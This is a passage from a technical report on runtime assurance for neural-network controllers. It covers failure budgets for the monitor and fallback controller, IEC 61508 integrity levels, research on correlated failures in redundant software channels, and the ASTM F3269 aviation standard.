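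Two values of b can therefore make sense, one for handovers after a demand and one for needless handovers. If needless handovers happen mostly in easy states, the second value may be much lower, which makes the requirement milder. If the handover itself is dangerous, as for the car, a single average based on tests of real emergencies would hide that danger.

### Working backwards from the monitor

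A project may have a monitor before it has a certified network, and the designers then need to know how good the network must be. Suppose that they can justify m = 10⁻⁴, one miss in 10,000 demands. For the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the demand rate may be at most

λ ≤ 4 × 10⁻⁸ / 10⁻⁴ = 4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

The network may therefore cause a demand in at most 4 × 10⁻⁵ of six-minute missions, and the certificate must be about 0.99996. For a machine whose accidents cause financial loss but seldom kill anyone, the target might be 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the budget were split in the same proportions, the demand rate could be as high as 0.04 per hour, and a certificate of about 0.996 would be enough.

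The table lists these cases and adds one for the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹, which applies to a single failure condition. All assume one needless switch per hundred hours and the same 40/40/20 split.

| Target, accidents per hour | Certificate for six minutes | Demands per hour (λ) | Highest m | Highest b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.996 | 0.04 | 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.99 | 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
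| 10⁻⁷ | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.99996 | 0.0004 | 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.9999996 | 0.000004 | 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

The target determines whether a network under runtime assurance needs only a modest certificate, as people who favour the approach sometimes say. Whatever the target, a monitor with m = 10⁻⁴ allows the network 4,000 times as many failures as it could have if it had to meet the target alone, because its share of the budget is 0.4 and 0.4/10⁻⁴ = 4,000. At a target of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the required certificate is modest, since the network may fail in four missions in a thousand.

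With a failure budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the requirement on the network is still demanding, though much looser than if the network ran alone. It may cause one demand in 2,500 hours of operation, whereas a network on its own could fail only once in ten million hours. A certificate of 0.99996 is within the range that Badings and colleagues have verified, but their method works only if the plant is small enough.

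The word is wrong for the aviation figure. The certificate would have to exceed the 0.999999 that they consistently reach, and the fallback controller could fail only once in 25 million handovers. Needless switches cause nearly all the handovers in that case, so a better network would not reduce the demands on the fallback controller.

A low certificate can still be useful when the target is strict, but only with an extremely good monitor. The network certified at 0.99 is useful only if someone can justify m = 4 × 10⁻⁷, which depends as much on evidence as on design.

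### Which event the certificate should cover

So far the certificate has concerned the probability of reaching an unsafe state, but the mathematics works for any set of states that the designers label unsafe. There are two natural choices. One is the states that are actually unsafe, such as those in which the car touches an obstacle. The other is all states outside the trigger set, which is the set of states in which the monitor lets the network keep control.

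Handovers and demands are different events because the monitor has to act early. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as watching for imminent violations of the safety constraints. A network that brakes late but firmly may cross the monitor's threshold every day without ever being about to hit anything. Each crossing produces a handover without a demand.

A certificate for staying out of the unsafe states limits the demand rate λ, which determines the requirement on m. A certificate for staying inside the trigger set limits how often the monitor takes control away, roughly λ + φ, which determines the requirement on b. For example, a network certified at 0.9999 for staying out of the unsafe states and 0.99 for staying inside the trigger set causes at most 0.001 demands and 0.1 handovers per hour, so the requirements are m ≤ 4 × 10⁻⁵ and b ≤ 4 × 10⁻⁷.

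Designers who have only the trigger-set certificate can use it for both purposes. The plant has to leave the trigger set before it becomes unsafe, so there can be no more demands than departures. This is safe, but it tightens the limit on m from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁷.

The opposite shortcut is dangerous. If the designers had only the certificate for the unsafe states and forgot the needless switches, they would conclude that b may be as high as 4 × 10⁻⁵. With 0.1 handovers per hour, the fallback controller would then cause 4 × 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, forty times the whole budget.

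The trigger-set certificate is usually harder to obtain. The danger score V must rise more steeply because it has to reach its full height by the monitor's threshold, well short of the obstacle. The certificate also covers only the plant's true state. It leaves out handovers that occur because sensor noise makes the plant appear to have left the trigger set, or because a check times out. The designers have to measure these handovers separately and add them to the ones the certificate covers.

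Handovers are fairly easy to count because the log records each one. At a rate of one per hundred hours, a thousand hours of operation would produce about ten. Demands are harder to count because the log doesn't show what the network would have done if it had kept control. Engineers have to simulate the rest of each episode to decide whether the handover was needed, and that judgment is only as accurate as the simulation.

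### How the process industry limits such claims

Chemical plants and refineries have long combined ordinary controllers with separate protection systems, which sense a dangerous condition and, for example, open a valve. The general standard for such protection, IEC 61508, grades it by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. There are two scales, which King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, sets side by side:

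| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

On the first scale, the monitor and the fallback controller form one protective function, whose failure probability is about m + b. For the network certified at 0.99996, this sum is just over 10⁻⁴, at the strict end of SIL 3. For the network certified at 0.9999, it is in SIL 4. For the network certified at 0.99, it is about 8 × 10⁻⁷, more than ten times below the strictest band in the standard.

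But IEC 61508 uses the first scale only in low demand mode, which means no more than one demand a year. A taxi in continuous operation with λ = 0.0004 per hour would have three or four demands a year, so it belongs on the second scale. A private car with the same software, driven 400 hours a year, would have one demand about every six years.

King explains why engineers need the second scale. Suppose that a protection system breaks down once in 25 years and that technicians test it every year. On average it has been broken for half a year by the time they find out, so it is out of action 2% of the time. With one demand in ten years, multiplying gives one accident in 500 years, which is right. With a hundred demands a year, it gives two accidents a year, which is absurd for a system that breaks down only once in 25 years. King's corrected formula is

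H = r(1 − exp(−DT/2)),

where r is the protection system's own breakdown rate, D the demand rate and T the time between tests. For small D this is close to D × rT/2, the ordinary product. For large D it levels off at r.

The choice of scale can change the required level. King describes a pressure vessel with about 22 demands a year, for which the second scale calls for SIL 1. The first scale would have led the designers to buy a more expensive SIL 2 system they didn't need.

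This correction could be very tempting in runtime assurance. The budget's share for missed demands, 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, falls in SIL 3 on the second scale whatever the demand rate. For the network certified at 0.99, the same share meant a miss probability far lower than SIL 4 requires. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, observe that the process-industry standard, IEC 61511, permits either measure when there is more than one demand a year but gives no guidance on how to choose. In their example, going from 2 to 20 demands a year raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3 on the first scale and leaves it unchanged on the second.

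Designers should express a monitor's silent breakdowns as a rate per hour and its misjudgements as a probability per demand. If the monitor's computer breaks down silently, the next demand causes an accident. King's limit applies here, because such accidents can't happen more often than the computer breaks down. A working monitor can also misjudge a situation, for example by classifying a grey truck as part of the road. It can do so at every demand of that kind, so these accidents increase in proportion to the demand rate, with no such limit. For a monitor that depends on cameras, misjudgements may well matter more than breakdowns.

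IEC 61511 also limits how much credit an ordinary controller can earn, meaning one that the manufacturer did not develop to a functional safety standard. IEC (2003), the International Electrotechnical Commission, set two limits in the first edition:

- As a source of demands, an ordinary controller may not claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.
- As a protection layer, it may not claim to reduce risk by a factor of ten or more.

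The consultancy Kenexis says both are still in force. It says the first is probably the most debated sentence in the standard, because an engineer who claims a better rate is in effect declaring an ordinary control loop to be a SIL 1 safety system.

These rules do not apply to cars or aircraft, but they show what a cautious industry would accept. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour corresponds to a certificate of 0.999999 for six minutes, so a stronger certificate would earn a neural controller no further credit. With λ fixed at 10⁻⁵, the target of 10⁻⁷ requires m ≤ 4 × 10⁻³, which is within SIL 2. The aviation figure requires m ≤ 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is in SIL 4, and IEC tells process designers to avoid needing that level wherever reasonably practicable. Rushby suggests a similar division for aircraft, where a system that must reach 10⁻⁹ per hour combines main software assured to about 10⁻⁵ with a monitor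 developed to the strictest level.

The second limit rules out a monitor developed like ordinary software. If the network causes 10⁻⁵ demands per hour and the monitor misses more than one in ten, missed demands alone cause more than 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, over ten times the total budget in the worked example. Under these rules, no level of certification for the network could make up for such a monitor.

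## When may the failure probabilities of controller and monitor be multiplied?

In the budget formula, m is the monitor's miss rate on the demands that the neural controller causes. Engineers seldom know that rate. They are more likely to know how often the controller and the monitor each fail when tested alone, and multiplying those two rates is valid only if the failures are independent.

Most research on this question concerns pairs of conventional programs that protect a nuclear reactor or control an aircraft. Each program is a channel, meaning a part that could keep the system safe by itself, so the pair fails only when both channels fail on the same demand.

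### Why separately built channels fail together

Some demands are harder than others, and Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed what follows from this. They imagine all the programs that programmers might write to one specification. For each demand x, let θ(x) be the fraction of these programs that fail on it. Two teams that work separately in effect draw two programs at random from this population. On any given demand the draws are independent, so both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all demands gives

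P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average failure probability of one program. A variance is never negative, so on average such programs fail together at least as often as multiplication predicts. The prediction is exact only if all demands are equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins. Suppose each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time overall. Neither coin affects the other, but because both are tossed under the same condition, they both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than 0.5² = 0.25.

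If the channels come from different populations, each has its own function θ, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB).

The extra term can be much larger than the product. Suppose that one demand in 100 is hard, and that each channel fails on 10% of hard demands and 0.01% of easy ones. Each channel then fails on about 0.0011 of all demands, so multiplication predicts that both fail on 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of them. The true figure is

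0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁴,

about 83 times higher. Almost all the joint failures happen on hard demands, so better performance on easy ones barely helps. If engineers removed every failure on easy demands, the predicted figure would fall to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ and the true one would still be 1.0 × 10⁻⁴.

Adding more channels helps less than it would if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on average on two inputs in 10,000 and vote on the output. If their failures were independent, five programs would be enough to bring the failure probability of the vote below 10⁻⁹. It takes seventeen if inputs vary in difficulty as much as Eckhardt and Lee thought realistic. If more than half of all programs would get a certain input wrong, adding programs makes the vote more likely to get it wrong.

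### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

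The programs were individually very good: six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Had the failures been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 such inputs. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected one, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

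About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think an unclear specification had caused any of the common faults they had examined. Using two universities did not prevent these faults either, since the common faults in their preliminary analysis all involved programs from both. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

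Knight and Leveson's result rules out assuming independence without evidence. Their experiment covered a single small application, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so they don't claim that the result holds for all software or that redundancy is useless.

The question is topical again because large language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with this. Making versions easier to write does not reduce the covariance, though, and versions from one model may well share more mistakes than versions from 27 students.

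### Deliberate diversity

The students were free to choose their own methods, and many had the same difficulties. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered developers who must use different methods. Demands that are hard for one method may then be easy for the other, which lowers the covariance and can make it negative. If the covariance is negative, the pair is safer than multiplication predicts. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reached a similar conclusion for redundant hardware, where the failure probability varies with the operating environment.

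To see how different the channels must be, suppose in the example above that each channel still finds one demand in 100 hard, but not always the same ones.

| Share of A's hard demands that are also hard for B | Probability that both fail | Compared with multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 83 times higher |
| Half | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 41 times higher |
| One in ten | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 times higher |
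| One in a hundred | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | the same |
| None | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 times lower |

Diversity helps at every step, but the pair only does as well as independent channels once the overlap is down to 1%. An engineer would have to know the overlap to that precision to justify multiplying the failure probabilities. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, doubt that developers could ever be certain that a particular pair has negative covariance. Debugging may also make the channels more alike, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models the resulting trade-off between reliability and diversity.

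### A channel that may have no faults

In one case, engineers may multiply without knowing the covariance. This case goes back to the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The reactor has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

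Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out what such a claim is worth. They call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. Let pA be the probability that channel A fails on a randomly selected demand, and let pB be the probability that channel B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. They prove that

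P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

The proof is short:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect channel never fails, so B must be imperfect. Therefore P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
2. By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side equals P(A fails given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).
3. Once we know pA, learning that B has a fault somewhere tells us nothing about whether A fails on this demand. The first factor is therefore pA and the second is pB.

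The third step would be invalid for two channels that both have faults. Learning that B has failed on this demand suggests that the demand is hard, which makes A more likely to fail too. Imperfection is a property of the whole channel, so knowing that a channel is imperfect doesn't indicate which demands are hard.

The first step makes the bound cautious, because it treats an imperfect B as if it failed every time A does. It also means the assessor doesn't need to know which demands B fails on. In the example with hard demands, however, B is known to fail, so its probability of imperfection is 1 and the bound is pA, no better than for A alone.

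A monitor's probability of imperfection differs from its miss rate, which is the fraction of demands it misses. If the probability of imperfection is 1%, there is a 99% chance that the monitor never misses a demand and a 1% chance that it has a fault, which every vehicle with the same monitor would share. Littlewood and Rushby interpret this probability as the proportion of imperfect programs among those that a comparable development process could produce.

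Proofs, reviews and failure-free tests can all make it more plausible that software is perfect, but a single failure in the final tests refutes it. A proof alone does not establish perfection, because it shows only that the software meets its specification, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for highly assured software.

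Rushby also applies the idea to single programs. A program's failure probability is at most the probability that it is imperfect times the probability that it fails if imperfect. Nuclear assessors traditionally test protection software to a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and in effect assume that it is imperfect. If verification justified even a 90% chance of perfection, testing to 10⁻³ would support the same claim.

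### Dependent beliefs

The theorem assumes that the assessor knows pA and pB. In practice an assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be dependent. If channel A fails in testing, for example, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so also doubt that B is perfect.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the requirements. If they did, pA is 10⁻⁴ and pB is 10⁻³. If they did not, pA is 10⁻² and pB is 0.1. On average, pA is then 1.1 × 10⁻³ and pB is 1.1 × 10⁻², and the product of these averages is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the relevant figure is the average of pA × pB, which is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, more than eight times higher. The difference is again the covariance of pA and pB, which here vary with whether the developers understood the requirements rather than with the difficulty of the demand.

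Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a third number. The assessor sets aside a probability C for the possibility that something common to both channels, such as a misread requirement, defeats them. In that case the assessor assumes that A certainly fails and B is certainly imperfect. If C covers everything that links the two beliefs, the assessor may multiply the rest:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

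where PA and PB are the assessor's average values of pA and pB when there is no such common fault. With C = 10⁻⁵, PA = 10⁻³ and PB = 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Cutting PB to a tenth, 10⁻³, lowers the bound only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because C now accounts for nearly all of it.

C is hard to reduce. British assessors commonly accept no claim better than about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, and the recommended limit for common-cause faults in civil nuclear systems is 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby adopt a limit of this kind, although they think a smaller value, such as 10⁻⁷, might be plausible for common faults alone. They leave open whether extreme reliability claims deserve scepticism or whether their method is too crude to support such claims.

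They also argue that hard demands should not link the two beliefs, since a machine-checked proof covers hard and easy demands alike. This is convincing when the case for B consists mainly of proof. The argument is weaker if the case relies heavily on testing, because a test set with too few hard demands would make both channels look better than they are.

Another method does not need C. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴. If the system's failure probability is not below 10⁻⁸, at least one of the two claims is false, which has a probability of at most 5% + 10%. The assessor can therefore be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸, whether or not the beliefs are dependent. Littlewood and Rushby quote the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The rule does not limit the failure probability in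 the other 15% of cases, so a failure budget cannot use 10⁻⁸ as an expected rate.

### False alarms and monitored aircraft systems

When either channel can shut a reactor down, either can also do so needlessly. Littlewood and Rushby call this a failure of commission, as opposed to a failure of omission, which is a failure to act on a demand. As with needless switches, making demands rarer does not reduce failures of commission.

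They then extend the analysis to aircraft systems in which one channel does all the work and a simple monitor raises an alarm if that channel misbehaves. This is closer to runtime assurance, because the working channel itself creates the demands. The rate of undetected failures is at most

M₁ + FA × PB₁,

where FA is the failure rate of the working channel, PB₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures, and M₁ is the rate of failures due to anything the two share, such as a sensor. In a failure budget, FA corresponds to the demand rate λ, PB₁ can serve as the limit on m, and M₁ is part of the bypass rate κ. The analysis stops at the alarm, so the probability that the fallback controller fails has to be added separately.

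Littlewood and Rushby regard PB₁ = 10⁻³ as a modest claim that reduces the risk considerably, but it isn't enough for the worked budget of 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour. With the network certified at 0.9999, the limit on m was 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is lower than any probability of imperfection they call credible. Certifying the network at 0.99996 raises the limit to 10⁻⁴, the lowest value they call credible.

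For false alarms, the corresponding bound is

M₂ + FB₂ × PB₂,

where M₂ covers shared mechanisms, PB₂ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect and FB₂ is the rate of false alarms if it is. When false alarms are dangerous, PB₂ might have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. If testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm, with FB₂ around 10⁻³, then a PB₂ of about 10⁻³ could be enough.

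In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel, and the one in charge had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to prevent false alarms, since the control computers had better data. The rule made the monitor depend on the computers it was supposed to check. Littlewood and Rushby would have preferred a monitor that checks how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have raised the alarm much earlier.

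The monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 blanked the pilots' displays during a stall. It implemented its specification perfectly, treating roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, but an extreme roll rate was a poor sign of faulty data. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong measure of how well a monitored property matches the event it is supposed to detect. The match is better on some occasions than on others, so it has to be treated as a reliability.

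### Weaker claims than perfection

Testing alone is a poor way to establish perfection. However many tests a channel passes, it may still have a fault that shows up extremely rarely. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore call a channel quasi-perfect if its failure probability is below some very small number ε. If pB is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, then

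P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB.

The second term is the same as before. The first covers the case in which B is quasi-perfect. In that case the pair fails no more often than B does, so its probability of failure is at most ε.

The right value of ε depends on how many demands the system will meet. A reactor with two demands a year for 50 years meets 100 in total. For a 99% chance of no failure over those demands, ε should be about 10⁻⁴, according to Zhao and colleagues. The same reasoning gives 10⁻⁸ for a fleet of cars that meets a million demands. The bound also cannot be smaller than ε. With pA = 10⁻³, pB = 10⁻² and ε = 10⁻⁴, the bound is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and more than nine tenths of it comes from ε.

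A different approach is for the assessor to state how likely it is that the failures are no worse than independent. Littlewood and Povyakalo developed it after talking to engineers who were licensing a two-channel protection system. The engineers had multiplied 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻² to claim 10⁻⁶, and hoped that their cautious figures for each channel would make up for some dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo wanted to put this hope on a formal footing. If d is the assessor's doubt that the failures are no worse than independent, and pA the smaller of the two failure probabilities, then

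P(system fails) ≤ (1 − d) × pA × pB + d × pA.

The last term covers the worst case, in which B fails whenever A does. For two channels that each fail on one demand in 1,000, a doubt of 10% gives a bound of about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplication. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, the bound drops to about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Reducing the doubt can save a great deal of testing. If the channels fail with probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, supporting a claim of 10⁻⁶ takes 43,667 failure-free demands with a doubt of 10%, but only 1,055 with a doubt of 1%. However, a doubt of 1% is difficult to justify. The experiment with 27 programs suggests that the doubt should be large without deliberate diversity.

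### The beta factor

For duplicated hardware, engineers commonly use a simpler correction called the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable both channels. If each channel fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 10⁻³ and β = 0.05, the first term, βp, is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the second is only 9 × 10⁻⁷, so the product of the two failure probabilities adds little to the total. Making both channels ten times more reliable reduces the total by a factor of about ten, whereas multiplication would predict a factor of a hundred. The example with hard demands corresponds to a β of about 0.09.

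The model suits identical units, such as two pumps of the same make, for which there may be failure records to estimate β from. For a neural controller and its monitor, β would equal m, the fraction of the network's failures that the monitor misses. A β of 0.01 is respectable for pumps, but here, with 0.001 demands per hour, missed demands would cause 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, a hundred times the entire budget in the worked example.

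### Which monitors qualify?

Littlewood and Rushby had conventional software in mind and left adaptive control for future work, so applying their theorem to neural controllers is an inference. The inference seems safe for the controller itself, because the proof uses only how often channel A fails. Channel A can therefore be a neural network whose demand rate is limited by a certificate.

The monitor has to be a plausible candidate for perfection. A Simplex monitor that predicts the next state and checks whether it lies in the recoverable region may qualify, because it is small and deterministic, and engineers can prove both the code and the region correct for every state in the plant model. But these proofs only show that the monitor is perfect relative to the model, while the theorem requires that it never miss a demand in the real world.

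Suppose the monitor or its region has a 10⁻⁴ probability of being wrong for the model, and the road is more slippery than the model allows on 0.1% of demands. If the monitor acts too late on those demands, its probability of failure per demand, m, is about 1.1 × 10⁻³. At 0.001 demands per hour, this gives about 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, ten times the budget in the worked example. Nearly all of these accidents are due to the slippery road. Slippery roads may also account for a much larger share of demands than of driving time, since a network trained on the same model is likely to drive badly there too.

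Designers can partly avoid this by putting worst-case limits into the model. For the braking car, they could assume that the brakes always decelerate it by at least 4 m/s², though this would cause more needless switches. That assumption is either true or false for the car's whole time in service, so an assessor can include the doubt about it in the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If the network's certificate relies on the same limit, the doubt affects both channels and belongs in the shared term instead.

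A monitor trained to recognise danger, or one whose threshold was tuned to an acceptable error rate, does not qualify. The method in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, for example, keeps the rate of missed dangers below a chosen limit, which presupposes that the monitor will miss some. Such a monitor's probability of imperfection is effectively 1, so under the theorem it does not reduce the calculated failure probability. It may still be very useful, but its designers need to know its miss rate on the demands that this particular network causes. A rate measured on ordinary driving could be off by a factor like the 83 in the example, especially if the network and the monitor learned from the same data.

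Such a monitor fails to qualify because of the evidence for it, not because it uses a neural network. If a verifier has checked a monitor's neural danger score on every cell of the state space, the claim is as general as one for a handwritten formula. A monitor supported only by test results could at best be called quasi-perfect, and for the fleet with a million demands, its developers would have to show that it misses no more than one demand in a hundred million.

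## What do aviation standards require of the parts around an unassured controller?

A designer who cannot show that a neural controller is reliable enough to fly an aircraft can still try to certify the parts around it. The main standard for this is ASTM International's F3269, which describes how to build runtime assurance around a function that was not developed to aviation standards. F3269 sets no reliability figure for the neural controller, but large passenger airplanes must also satisfy a rule on unnoticed failures, which effectively sets one.

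### From drones to other aircraft

The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covers drone functions that would take an unreasonable effort to certify in the usual way. Conventional software standards expect developers to write requirements for the software, trace each one to the code, and show that the code does nothing unintended. This is hard for a neural network because its behaviour comes from training rather than from code written to meet requirements.

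The second edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), dropped "unmanned" from the title. ASTM still wrote it with drones in mind, but suggests that the practice may also suit parts of crewed aircraft and ground systems. The unassured function can also be a human pilot, as in one appendix, which describes a system that takes control from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground. A licence is some evidence of skill, but a licensed pilot can still become disoriented or lose consciousness.

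The 2021 edition also lets the monitor check the network's commands directly, whereas the first edition assumed it would check the aircraft's state. A catalogue of ASTM standards listed no later edition in June 2026.

### What F3269 asks of each part

An F3269 system has five parts. Sensor data pass through an input manager to the monitor and the fallback controller, and the monitor controls a switch that selects which controller's commands reach the aircraft. The fifth part is the unassured function, which ASTM calls the complex function. It could be a neural controller.

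Everything except the unassured function must reach a level of design assurance set by a safety assessment. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the second edition of the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the intended level is the one the function itself would have needed. They wrote while ASTM members were still voting on that edition. If a flight controller would have required the strictest level, its monitor, switch, input manager and fallback controller all require it instead. The assurance work therefore moves to parts that should be simpler.

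ASTM asks very little of the unassured function. It recommends, but does not require, that designers test the function properly and don't use runtime assurance to make up for poor design. In the 2017 edition, ASTM also warned that if the fallback controller activates repeatedly in one mission, the function may be performing improperly.

The input manager must turn untrusted data into data that the other assured parts can use. It checks that each value is possible (a compass heading, for example, must be between 0 and 360 degrees) and that independently measured values are consistent under known models of behaviour. It must also report the accuracy and age of its data. The checks can themselves cause problems, as a similar check did on American Airlines Flight 903.

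The monitor must evaluate the system continuously and detect behaviour that indicates it will leave the safe state. If there are several monitors, an arbitrator must resolve conflicts between their outputs so that the switch receives exactly one instruction at a time. The switch may take instructions only from the monitor, and changing controllers must not cause a harmful jolt.

The fallback controller may use only data that the input manager has approved. Its commands must be ready when the monitor selects it, and it must keep the system within limits the designers set in advance. ASTM treats any violation of those limits as a failure of the runtime assurance system, whichever part caused it.

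### Coverage and timing

Designers must also work out where the system can operate, which ASTM calls its coverage. For each fallback controller i, let Rᵢ be the set of operating conditions in which design-time evidence shows that it can keep the aircraft safe. For each monitor j, let Mⱼ be the set in which it can detect misbehaviour. The coverage is then

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …),

the conditions in which at least one fallback controller and at least one monitor work.

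Suppose a drone's monitor works only below 100 m, and its fallback controller can land it in winds of up to 12 m/s. The drone may then fly under neural control only within both limits. If the designers add a parachute that works at 50 m or higher in any wind, the drone may also fly under neural control in stronger winds between 50 and 100 m. ASTM still forbids using the system in stronger winds below 50 m.

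The formula omits Nagarajan and colleagues' requirement that the monitor trigger a fallback controller suited to the situation. For example, the monitor on a drone at 30 m must not choose the parachute. Coverage also shows only where the parts can do their job, while the failure budget also requires the probability that they fail there.

The standard also requires designers to measure and allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. In the first edition, whose text ASTM reprinted in a comparison of the two editions, the response time is the sum of the delays in the inputs, in the monitor and switch, and in starting the fallback controller. The recovery time is the response time plus the time the vehicle takes to recover, and the monitor's threshold must leave room for all of it. For the car braking from 20 m/s, the response time was 0.3 seconds and stopping took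 another 4.2 seconds, so the recovery time was about 4.5 seconds.

F3269's requirements give no numbers for dividing the failure budget. The monitor must detect dangerous behaviour and the fallback controller must stay within the limits, but F3269 gives no allowable failure rate for either. Taken literally, the requirements set both the miss probability m and the fallback failure probability b to zero. For needless switches, ASTM recommends that designers aim for an acceptable false-alarm rate and write it into the specification, but it lets them choose the rate.

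### A learning autopilot with two backups

One of the appendices applies the architecture to an autopilot that uses machine learning and keeps learning in flight. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the example, which came from Mike Vukas, a software specialist at the FAA. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the runtime assurance system overrides it with a fallback controller. The pilot is a second backup and can disconnect the autopilot or take hold of the controls.

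For large airplanes, the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so the pilot's success rate can't be a third factor in the budget. An applicant can't, for example, divide b by ten because the pilot would rescue nine out of ten flights on which the fallback controller failed. Instead, applicants have to show that the pilots will recognise the problem and can act in time without an excessive workload. If they succeed, the analysis assumes that the pilots do the right thing; otherwise, the design or the task has to change.

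The large-airplane guidance doesn't apply to the small airplanes in the example, but the difficulty is the same. A pilot who has watched the autopilot fly well for 500 hours may need several seconds to realize that both it and its fallback have failed. That may be soon enough at cruising altitude, but probably not just before landing.

Another appendix, by Christoph Torens of the German Aerospace Center, concerns a cargo drone that must stay away from populated areas. If the drone crosses a virtual fence, the fallback terminates the flight. This is acceptable because nobody is on board or below, but it would not be acceptable for an airliner.

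### Assurance levels for a function and its monitor

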